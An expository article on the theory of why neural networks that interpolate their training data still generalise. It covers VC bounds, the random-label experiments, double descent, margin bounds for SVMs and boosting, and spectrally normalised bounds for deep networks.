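# Why neural networks that fit their training data perfectly still generalise: margin bounds, simplicity bias and the evidence against them

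## Networks that fit every training example and still predict well

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In image classification, the function turns a picture's pixel values into a score for each possible label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights using a set of labelled examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes a small batch of examples and measures how wrong the scores are with a smooth function called the loss. It computes how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss on that batch, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats, usually passing over the whole training set many times.

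*Training error* is the share of mistakes on the training examples, and *test error* is the share of mistakes on new examples from the same source. The *generalisation gap* is test error minus training error. The theory below assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. A lookup table that stores every training picture with its label, and returns a random label for any other picture, has zero training error and a very large generalisation gap.

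A network is *overparameterised* when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training set. It *interpolates* when it fits every training example, so its training error is zero. Statisticians have long seen interpolation as a sign that a model will predict poorly on new data. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes a popular textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". It also cites a 1995 note in which the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised neural networks avoid this problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on 50,000 pictures in ten categories. It labelled all 50,000 correctly and still got 85.75% right on new pictures, where guessing would get 10%.

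### The classical bound

If a function is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an average over n independent draws, so it is close to the true error rate when n is large. With 50,000 examples, the difference is typically about a fifth of a percentage point. But training picks the function after looking at the examples, and a search through enough functions will find some that fit by luck. The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis addressed this with a stronger guarantee, called *uniform convergence*, that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. When it holds, the guarantee covers whichever function in the class the training method picks.

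Whether it holds depends on the *capacity* of the class, meaning how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary labels. For problems with two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling.

Straight lines in the plane are a small example. A line labels the points on one side "plus" and those on the other "minus". Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labelled in eight ways, and lines can produce all eight, because a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three on the same side. For any four points, there is a labelling that no line can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the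 other, because the diagonals cross. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

A line in the plane has three adjustable numbers, so its VC dimension equals its parameter count, but this does not hold in general. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension, an example given in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026). For networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, Bartlett, Harvey and Liaw (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log W, where W is the number of weights and L is the number of layers. They also constructed networks that nearly reach this limit, so W is a low estimate of the VC dimension.

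The classical bound then reads, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

test error − training error ≤ √(VC dimension / n)

for every function in the class simultaneously, with high probability over the draw of the n training examples. In words, the gap is small when the examples far outnumber the VC dimension. The practical advice that follows is to enlarge the class until it contains a good function and to stop before the right-hand side grows too big. Plotted against capacity, test error should trace a U.

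For the network above, using the 1.6 million parameters as the VC dimension and 50,000 as n gives a bound of √32, or about 5.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so every function, even one that guesses, has a gap below 5.7. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 160 million training images, and more still if the true VC dimension replaced the parameter count.

A vacuous bound is still true. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that finite capacity is the condition for a guarantee that covers every possible data distribution, and that a network can do well on one particular distribution without that guarantee. An obvious repair was to apply the bound only to the functions that SGD reaches. These may be a small part of what the architecture can express, in which case the bound would become informative. The size of this smaller class is called *effective capacity*.

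### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training would stall when the labels were random. They trained standard architectures on a normal image dataset, then again on a copy in which every label had been replaced with a randomly drawn one. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. The random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy in the second run has to be at chance.

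It did not. They used two image collections: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1,281,167 pictures in a thousand classes. These are the accuracies, in percent, with every explicit safeguard against overfitting switched off:

| Network and dataset | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
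| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The ImageNet network memorised over 1.2 million meaningless labels without retuning. All four CIFAR-10 networks fit the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranges from about 50% to 86%, so you can't tell from a perfect fit alone which of them will predict well.

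Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of all images by one common permutation, then by a separate permutation for each image, and finally replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training set, and they began to fit pure noise sooner than real images with random labels. In another series of experiments, the researchers randomised each label with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The networks reached zero training error at every probability, while test error climbed steadily to 90% as the probability rose. So at intermediate probabilities, the networks learned the remaining signal and also memorised the random labels.

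The memorising is less surprising given a short theorem in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they all land at different points (d weights), puts the kink of one ReLU unit just before each point (n weights), and solves for the n output weights. A solution always exists because each unit is zero at all the points before its kink, which makes the system of equations triangular. For CIFAR-10 as they cropped it, the network needs 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

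*Regularisers* are techniques that hold a network back from overfitting. The experiments covered data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or otherwise altered copies of the pictures), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). On CIFAR-10, turning off cropping and weight decay lowered the small Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet the drop was much larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, though augmentation alone brought accuracy back to 72.95%. Even 59.80% is nearly six hundred times better than chance with a thousand classes, so regularisation cannot be the main reason the network generalises. It also did not prevent memorisation, since the ImageNet network still learned 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay on. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when trained with weight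 decay.

### What the experiment rules out

Restricting uniform convergence to the functions SGD can reach does not explain generalisation, because that class is also large. If it had low capacity, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels, including random ones. But on random labels, SGD reached zero training error while test error was 90%.

The same reasoning covers any quantity that depends only on the architecture and the training method. Such a quantity has the same value in both runs, so a bound built on it must be at least 90 points, the gap on random labels, even for the true labels, where the gap is 14 points. This rules out the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity (how well a class of functions can fit random labels on average) and uniform stability (the most that swapping one training example can change the loss on any input). *The paper that killed deep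 learning theory*, a retrospective essay on an online forum, credits the experiment with ending the optimism of 2016 that some such measure would work. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) turned the argument into a test, under which a measure that has the same value on real and randomised labels cannot be a good measure of generalisation.

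Quantities that also depend on the data could still explain generalisation, because the weights at the end of training differ between the two runs, and anything computed from them may differ too. Belkin makes this point about margin bounds, which can still give informative guarantees for interpolating networks if the true labels contain little noise.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the whole affair was overblown, because a suitable bound had existed for decades. Before seeing any data, spread a total weight of 1 over all the functions in a countable class, and let P(h) be the share that function h receives. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

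test error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

for every h. The size of the class has dropped out, and only the share of the function that training actually found matters. Give short descriptions the larger shares, so that a function with a b-bit description gets about 2^(−b). Fitting 50,000 random ten-way labels takes a description of about 166,000 bits, since each label carries 3.3, and the square root then comes to about 1.07. The bound is vacuous, as it ought to be. A network that fits the true labels and compresses to 1,400 bits would have a guaranteed gap below 0.1. Wilson reports a bound of this family that holds the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. He also reproduces the partly-random-label result with a Gaussian process, an older method that is not a neural network.

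Wilson is right that the random-label test does not count against bounds that are tighter for more compressible networks. But these bounds do not explain why training would find such networks, which is most of what people wanted to know.

### Double descent

The U-shaped curve describes only part of how test error changes with model size. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size on a fixed dataset and found that test error falls, rises to a peak, then falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U. They named the pattern *double descent*. The peak sits at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit the training set. For a two-layer network on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, that was about 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the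 number of classes. They argue that a model at the threshold has almost no choice about how to fit the data and ends up with an irregular function, whereas a larger model has many ways to fit, including smoother functions with smaller weights. The effect can be large. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 go from about 27.6% test accuracy near the threshold to 72.0% far beyond it. Double descent does not always appear, however. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it is not expected when training stops early, and it generally does not show up in studies of how language models improve with size. Wilson traces the first observations of it to 1989. Theorists can derive the curve exactly for linear and kernel models, but *Deep Learning Theory through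 the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still lists deep networks as an open case.

### Two proposed answers

Fitting the training data cannot by itself explain good predictions. By the theorem above, a two-layer network with 122,352 weights can label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. The networks that training finds must differ from that one in some way. One proposal is that they separate the classes with a large *margin*, an idea that starts with Vapnik. This means that the correct label's score exceeds every other label's by a wide gap relative to the size of the weights. The other proposal is that networks favour simple functions, so that of all the functions that fit real data, training tends to find one that follows the pattern in it.

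## Margin bounds for linear classifiers

Margin theory began with linear classifiers, where you can draw the margin as a distance. A linear classifier for two labels, +1 and −1, has a weight vector w and an offset b. It computes f(x) = w·x + b for an input x, then predicts +1 if f(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form a *hyperplane*, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. You can read f(x) as the score of +1 minus the score of −1. The margin of an example x with label y is the correct label's score minus the other's, which equals y·f(x). It is positive when x lies on the correct side of the hyperplane.

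Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every margin by ten but leaves the hyperplane where it was. Dividing by the length of w, written |w|, removes this effect. The *normalised margin* y·f(x)/|w| is the distance from x to the hyperplane, with a minus sign if x is on the wrong side. For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −5, then |w| = 5 and the point (3, 4) has f(x) = 20, so it lies 20/5 = 4 units from the line. The margin of a hyperplane on a training set, written γ, is the smallest normalised margin of any point in the set. Writers on linear classifiers usually drop the word "normalised", since the distance is the only margin they use.

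### Vapnik's result

Without any condition on the margin, hyperplanes in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so the classical bound is vacuous once d exceeds the number of examples. Vapnik showed in a 1982 book that a margin condition can lower the VC dimension a great deal. If all the points lie in a ball of radius R, then hyperplanes that stay at least γ away from every point have VC dimension at most

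min(R²/γ², d) + 1,

with R²/γ² rounded up to a whole number. For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, this gives at most 101, whether d is a thousand or a billion.

Early proofs assumed that one particular symmetrical arrangement of the points is the easiest to separate under all labellings. Hush and Scovel (2001), in *On the VC Dimension of Bounded Margin Classifiers*, proved the assumption and also gave a short second proof that avoids it. In the second proof, suppose an even number k of points can be separated with margin γ under every labelling. Choose a labelling with as many +1s as −1s, and a hyperplane w·x + b = 0 that separates the points with this margin, where w has length 1. Each point x with label y then satisfies y(w·x + b) ≥ γ. Adding up the k inequalities cancels b, because the labels balance, and leaves w·(Σ yx) ≥ kγ. Since w has length 1, the vector Σ yx has length at least kγ.

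However, adding and subtracting vectors in equal numbers mostly cancels them. Averaged over all balanced labellings, the squared length of Σ yx is at most k²R²/(k − 1), so at least one labelling gives a length of at most kR/√(k − 1). Since the length must also be at least kγ, it follows that γ ≤ R/√(k − 1), and so k ≤ R²/γ² + 1 in any dimension.

### Support vector machines

If capacity depends on the margin, the natural method is to choose, among all hyperplanes that separate the training set, the one with the largest margin. This is the *support vector machine* (SVM). To find it, scale w and b so that the closest training point has y·f(x) = 1. The margin is then 1/|w|, and making it large is the same as making |w| small:

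minimise |w|², subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This problem has a single best solution, and standard optimisation methods reach it. Only the points exactly at the margin, the *support vectors*, determine the hyperplane. A *soft margin* version handles classes that no hyperplane separates by letting some points violate the condition with a penalty. Gradient descent can approach the maximum-margin hyperplane even when the loss has no explicit margin term.

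Vapnik's result made it reasonable to look for hyperplanes in enormous spaces. An SVM can separate the classes using a much longer list of features, such as all products of up to five of an input's coordinates. A hyperplane in this feature space corresponds to a curved boundary in the original one. Vapnik's *Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* gives the example of polynomials of degree 4 or 5 on 200 inputs, which need a feature space with a billion dimensions. The SVM doesn't have to compute these features, because it uses only inner products between examples, and a simple formula called a *kernel* gives those directly from the original inputs. With a margin of a tenth of the radius, the VC dimension in the billion-dimensional space would still be at most 101.

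Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, tested how well this reasoning predicts real error. He trained SVMs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits using Gaussian kernels, whose feature space is infinite-dimensional, and varied the width of the kernel. For each width he put R²/γ² into the classical bound in place of the VC dimension. The bound was about 100 times higher than the measured test error, but both were lowest at the same width. When he repeated the test for the digits 2 to 9, the squared width that minimised the bound was always within a factor of two of the best one. R²/γ² was therefore useful for choosing between classifiers, even though the bound was too loose to guarantee a low error.

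### The margin is known only after training

The argument for SVMs had a gap, because uniform convergence applies to a class of functions fixed before seeing the data. The set of hyperplanes with margin at least 0.1 on the training set is not such a class, since it depends on the data. The class fixed in advance contains every hyperplane, and its VC dimension in d dimensions is d + 1.

Vapnik's theorem is also hard to apply to new examples, because it concerns thick hyperplanes, which do not label points inside the margin, and test points can fall there. Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, notes that the standard definition of VC dimension does not cover functions that leave some inputs unlabelled. He also found that Vapnik's 1998 textbook first proves the theorem only for a setting where the learner already has the unlabelled test points, and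 later uses it without that condition. Burges could make the argument rigorous only for a relative of the SVM that counts any point inside the margin, or outside the ball, as correct. He wrote that no existing theory guaranteed good performance for SVMs themselves.

Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues closed the gap in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998), and Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor published the result for SVMs in 1999. They kept the class of all hyperplanes but measured its capacity at a given scale. A set of points is *fat-shattered* at scale γ if, for every labelling, some function in the class labels every point correctly with margin at least γ. The *fat-shattering dimension* is the size of the largest such set. The functions in this class are defined everywhere, so test points inside the margin are no longer a problem, and the cancellation argument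 above limits the dimension to roughly R²/γ². Because the margin isn't known before training, one can prove the bound for a list of margin levels and divide the permitted probability of failure among them. A guarantee then holds at a level close to whatever margin training achieves.

With n training examples and R = 1, the 1999 theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hyperplane with margin γ on all of them has

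test error ≤ c · (ln²(n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n),

where c is a fixed constant. The constants made the first margin bounds useless in practice. According to *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, they were around 1,000 where anyone had stated them, and a new proof reduced them to 9 or 18.

### A proof using Rademacher complexity

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, developed a method that gives a cleaner proof and small constants. Take n examples and flip a fair coin for each, recording σ = +1 or σ = −1. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class F is

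Rad(F) = the average, over samples and coin flips, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σ·f(x) that any f in F attains.

Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best function in a class can match random +1 and −1 labels on the sample. A class with one function has complexity 0, because the function's correlation with random labels averages to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of labels on the sample has complexity 1.

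For any class G of functions with values between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every g in G satisfies

average of g on new data ≤ average of g on the training set + 2·Rad(G) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term bounds how far the largest gap between the two averages, taken over all functions in G, is likely to rise above its mean. Changing one training example moves this gap by at most 1/n, so it rarely rises far. The term 2·Rad(G) bounds the mean. To show this, the proof uses a second sample of n fresh examples in place of the new data. Both samples come from the same distribution, so flipping a coin at each position to decide whether to swap the two examples doesn't change the distribution of the gap. The mean gap is then at most the sum of two noise-matching averages, one for each sample, which gives the factor of 2.

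Applying this to linear functions with |w| ≤ 1 and inputs of length at most R gives the margin bound. Essentially the same argument covers classifiers with an offset, since the offset can be treated as the weight on an extra constant input.

**Replacing the error count with a ramp.** An example's error is 1 if its margin is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. The ramp is a function of the margin that equals 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond. It is never below the error, so its average on new data is at least the test error. On the training set, the ramp is at most 1 for examples with margin below γ and 0 for the rest, so its average is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ.

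The ramp loss changes by at most 1/γ per unit of margin. By the standard contraction lemma, passing the functions in a class through a curve with slope at most 1/γ multiplies their Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. The lemma doesn't apply to the raw error count, which jumps from 1 to 0 and so has no finite slope. The labels don't affect the complexity, because a random sign multiplied by ±1 is still a random sign.

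**Bound the complexity of linear functions.** The quantity to maximise is (1/n) w·(Σ σx). Over all w of length at most 1, the best choice points in the direction of Σ σx, and the maximum is the length of that vector divided by n. When you square the length and average over the coin flips, the products of different examples cancel and leave Σ|x|², which is at most nR². The average length is therefore at most R√n, and

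Rad ≤ R/√n.

Putting the steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such w satisfies

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With R = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 50,000 and 99% confidence, the middle term is 2/(0.1 × √50,000) ≈ 0.089 and the last term is about 0.007. If every training example has margin at least 0.1, the test error is therefore at most about 9.6%, in any number of dimensions. The classical bound with a million dimensions would give √20, or about 4.5, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With this many examples, the margin bound is also vacuous for margins below about 0.009. At γ = 0.005, for example, the middle term alone is about 1.8.

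As written, the theorem holds for a level γ fixed in advance. Making it hold for all the levels 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.00 at once raises the last term only from 0.007 to 0.010, so one can choose the best of these levels after training. The best level is often larger than the smallest margin in the training set. Suppose that all examples have margin at least 0.1 and that 98% have margin at least 0.2. At γ = 0.2, the bound is 0.02 + 0.045 + 0.010 = 0.075, which is lower than at γ = 0.1 even though it counts 2% of the examples as mistakes.

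The bound also meets the requirement from Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, because it can take different values on real and random labels. With random two-way labels, every classifier has a test error of 50%. The inequality must still hold, so with 99% confidence no hyperplane can fit 50,000 such labels with a margin above about 0.018. In enough dimensions a hyperplane can still fit them, but it has to pass very close to some of the points.

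### How tight the bounds are

Theorists have since worked out almost exactly how much a margin can guarantee. Write L for the share of training examples with margin at most γ. Bartlett and Mendelson's bound shrinks like 1/(γ√n) even when L is zero, whereas the 1999 theorem shrinks like 1/(γ²n), which is much faster, but only when L is exactly zero. Grønlund and colleagues, in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020), joined the two cases in one formula and proved a lower bound that nearly matched it. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, removed the remaining difference, a factor of √(ln n / ln(e/L)). They proved that, with R = 1,

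test error ≤ L + c · (√(L·ln(e/L)/(γ²n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n)),

leaving out the terms for the confidence level. It is the first bound for linear classifiers that has the right dependence on the margin, on L, on n and on the confidence level all at once. In the worked example, γ²n is 500 and L is zero, so the bound is about 0.014 times c, against 0.089 for the middle term of the simpler bound. The theorem leaves c unspecified, so this figure shows how the error scales and does not guarantee a particular error rate.

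The upper bound is tight in the worst case. The lower bound implies that, for given values of γ, L and n, there is some data distribution on which a hyperplane with those values has an error this large, up to constants, so no theorem that uses only these quantities can improve on the upper bound. The error on a particular dataset may be far lower.

Grønlund and colleagues prove their bound by projecting the weight vector at random into about ln(γ²n)/γ² dimensions and rounding it to a point on a finite grid. This shifts the margin of most examples by less than γ/2, so a classifier with large margins keeps nearly all its predictions. Specifying a point on the grid takes a number of bits proportional to the number of dimensions. A linear classifier with a large margin is therefore close to one with a short description, and Wilson's bound is tighter for classifiers with short descriptions. Larsen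 and Schalburg improved the result by noticing that the mistakes introduced by rounding are about as common on the training set as on new data, so they mostly cancel.

### Boosting as an early test

The first serious dispute about margins as an explanation concerned *boosting*, which combines many simple classifiers by a weighted vote. The best-known version, AdaBoost, trains its classifiers one at a time. Before training the next one, it gives more weight to the training examples that the current vote gets wrong or only just gets right.

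In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a dataset of letters of the alphabet. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five trees, their combined vote had zero training error and a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 trees, the vote contained more than two million decision nodes, and its test error had fallen to 3.1%. An earlier bound, based on VC dimension, grew with the number of trees and predicted overfitting.

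Their explanation was that the margins kept growing after the training error reached zero. For a vote, the margin of an example is the share of the voting weight on the correct label minus the largest share on any other label, so it lies between −1 and 1. After five trees, about 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5. After 100 trees, none did. They proved that, with high probability, the test error is at most

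share of training examples with margin below θ + a term of order √(D/(nθ²)),

for every level θ, where D is the VC dimension of the individual trees and the expression ignores logarithmic factors. The number of trees does not appear. The reason is similar to the one for hyperplanes, since a random selection of roughly ln(n)/θ² trees from a vote with large margins almost always gives the same answer as the full vote. Schapire and colleagues also proved that AdaBoost raises margins quickly as long as every new tree beats guessing by a fixed amount. But they said plainly that the bounds were very loose and started to mean something only with tens of thousands of examples.

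Leo Breiman then tested the margin explanation directly in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999). He introduced an algorithm, later known as arc-gv, which is AdaBoost with different voting weights. The weights are chosen so that the smallest margin in the training set approaches the largest value possible. Breiman ran both methods with trees of the same number of leaves. Arc-gv produced higher margins across the whole training set but did worse on test data in almost every case, and he concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

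Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds of boosting and 16-leaf trees and confirmed Breiman's finding. The table gives averages over ten runs, with test errors in percent. Each cell lists AdaBoost first, then arc-gv.

| Dataset | Test error | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
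| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Their reply is based on the last column, which shows that arc-gv's trees were deeper, although they had the same number of leaves. There are more possible deep trees than shallow ones, so D is larger and the bound can be higher despite the better margins. The individual arc-gv trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five datasets. The depth explanation fits the ionosphere results well but fits the results for digits 1 and 7 poorly, because the depths there were almost equal and arc-gv's error was nearly double.

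They then held the complexity fixed by using decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, though mostly by small amounts, while arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three. AdaBoost's average margins were between 0.20 and 0.36, and arc-gv's were between 0.05 and 0.14. These results agree with Schapire and colleagues' bound, which depends on how many examples have margins below each level and can be low even if a few margins are small. Breiman had proved a sharper bound based on the minimum margin alone, which seemed to favour his interpretation. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) gave a bound that is sharper than Breiman's and uses the same quantities as Schapire and colleagues'.

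The original claim has been weakened to say that larger margins lower the error when everything else is equal. *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance* (2019) objects that even this goes beyond the theorem, which only gives a usually loose upper limit on the error. Better proofs are unlikely to settle the matter, because *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) proves that the margin bounds for voting classifiers are already close to the best possible for some data distributions. Because the bound is so far above the measured error, a method can have a smaller bound than another and still make more errors, as arc-gv did when Breiman measured complexity by the number of leaves.

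## Margin bounds for deep networks

In the late 1990s Peter Bartlett showed that in networks with one hidden layer, as in linear classifiers, the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than the size of the network. He stated this finding in the title of a 1996 paper. Suppose the units are sigmoids, which squash their input into a fixed range, and the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A. With high probability, the test error is then at most an estimate from the training set plus a term of order A³·√(ln d / n), ignoring other logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. Doubling A makes this term eight times larger, but adding hidden units does not change it as long as the limit A still holds.

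Deep networks took another two decades, partly because it was unclear what to divide the margin by.

### Normalising the margin

A deep ReLU network whose units have no offsets might give a picture of a cat a score of 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", a margin of 1. Multiplying every weight in one layer by 10 changes the scores to 30 and 20, because a ReLU unit turns ten times the input into ten times the output, so the factor passes through all the later layers. As in the linear case, the margin grows tenfold while every decision stays the same.

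For a deep network, the margin has to be divided by a product with one factor per layer, because multiplying any layer's weights by a constant multiplies the scores by that constant. Dividing by the length of the whole weight vector, as one does for a linear classifier, doesn't work, since multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing another by 10 changes that length but leaves the scores the same.

A natural choice is the product of the layers' *spectral norms*. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit. Such a limit is called a *Lipschitz constant* of the network.

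### The spectrally normalised bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a generalisation bound on this product. Their network multiplies the input by a weight matrix A₁, applies a fixed nonlinearity such as ReLU, multiplies by A₂, and so on for L layers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

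test error ≤ ramp loss at margin γ + Õ( ‖X‖_F · R · ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- The ramp loss is the training-set average of the same ramp as in the linear case.
- Õ hides constants and further logarithmic factors.
- ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length 1, it equals √n, and the main term becomes R·ln W/(γ√n), which has the same form as the linear bound.
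- W is the largest width of any layer, counting the input as a layer.
- R is the *spectral complexity* of the network (and no longer the radius of a ball, as in the linear case):

R = (ρ₁s₁ · ρ₂s₂ · … · ρ_L s_L) × ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The first bracket is the Lipschitz constant, where sᵢ is the spectral norm of Aᵢ and ρᵢ is the most that the nonlinearity can magnify a distance, which is 1 for ReLU. The second bracket corrects for how far each layer is from a reference matrix Mᵢ, which must be chosen before seeing the data. For each unit in the layer, the difference between its incoming weights and the reference weights is a vector, and bᵢ is the sum of these vectors' lengths. Bartlett and colleagues use zero as the reference for ordinary networks. For residual networks, whose layers add a change to a copy of their input, they suggest the identity matrix.

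The *normalised margin* of an example is its margin divided by R·‖X‖_F/n. When the references are zero, multiplying a layer by 10 multiplies both the margin and R by 10, so the normalised margin doesn't change. Without its logarithms, the main term of the bound is 1 divided by the normalised value of γ. The bound can therefore be informative only if most training examples have normalised margins well above 1.

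### How the proof works

The proof replaces the infinite set of possible networks with a finite list, called a *cover*. Every network in the set gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. The shorter the list can be, the lower the capacity of the set.

To cover one layer, we write its output on the training set, the product of its inputs and weights, as a weighted average of simple pieces. Each piece sends one input coordinate to one unit with a plus or minus sign, so a layer with d inputs and m units has 2dm pieces. If we draw k pieces at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and average them, the error shrinks like 1/√k. A number of draws proportional to (b/ε)² is therefore enough to come within ε of the true output. There are at most (2dm)^k possible draws, so the logarithm of the length of the list of possible averages is at most k·ln(2dm).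 This is why the width of the network appears only inside a logarithm. For d = m = 1,000, ln(2dm) is 14.5, and doubling both dimensions only raises it to 15.9.

Replacing a layer's output with the nearest item on its list introduces a small error, and each later layer can multiply that error by up to its spectral norm. If every layer is a ReLU layer with spectral norm 2 and each replacement adds an error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.01 after one layer, 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three and 10.23 after ten.

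The length of the combined list is the product of the lengths of the layers' lists, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. To hold the final error at ε, the errors in the early layers must be smaller, which makes their lists longer. Choosing the best division of the error among the layers produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2 in R. The logarithm of the combined list's length is then at most ‖X‖_F²·R²·ln(2W²)/ε².

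A short list of functions can't match random labels well, so the cover limits the Rademacher complexity. The proof combines covers at many values of ε to tighten this limit. Moving the scores by ε changes the ramp loss by at most 2ε/γ, which is how the margin enters the bound. The rest follows the linear proof and gives a bound for networks whose norms stay within limits set in advance. Dividing δ over a grid of such limits makes the bound hold for all networks at once.

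Bartlett and colleagues also give the version for preset limits with its constants. Its main term is 72·ln(2W)·ln(n)·‖X‖_F·R/(γn). On CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and W is at least 3,072, the number of values in an image, so with inputs of length 1 the term is at least about 30·R/γ. With zero references, R is at least the product of the spectral norms, and no margin can exceed 1.42 times that product. The term is therefore at least 21 for any γ that some training example reaches. For larger γ, the term and the ramp loss still add up to more than 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so with its constants included and zero references, the theorem guarantees nothing for any network on CIFAR-10. Researchers usually drop the constants and logarithms and compare what remains.

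### How the product grows with depth

Suppose every layer has spectral norm 2 and a ratio b/s of 10, inputs have length 1, and n is 50,000. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | R | Margin needed to bring the main term down to 1 | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 113 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,578 | 16 | 45 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 324,000 | 1,448 | 1,448 |
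| 20 | 1,048,576 | 938 million | 4.2 million | 1.5 million |

With ten or more layers, the bound is vacuous even for a network with the largest possible margin. A ratio of 10 is also optimistic, since a layer of 512 units, each with incoming weights of length 1, has b = 512. A network reaches the largest margin in the last column only if every layer stretches the input by its full spectral norm. Most real inputs don't point in the most stretched direction of every layer, so real margins grow much more slowly with depth than the product of the spectral norms.

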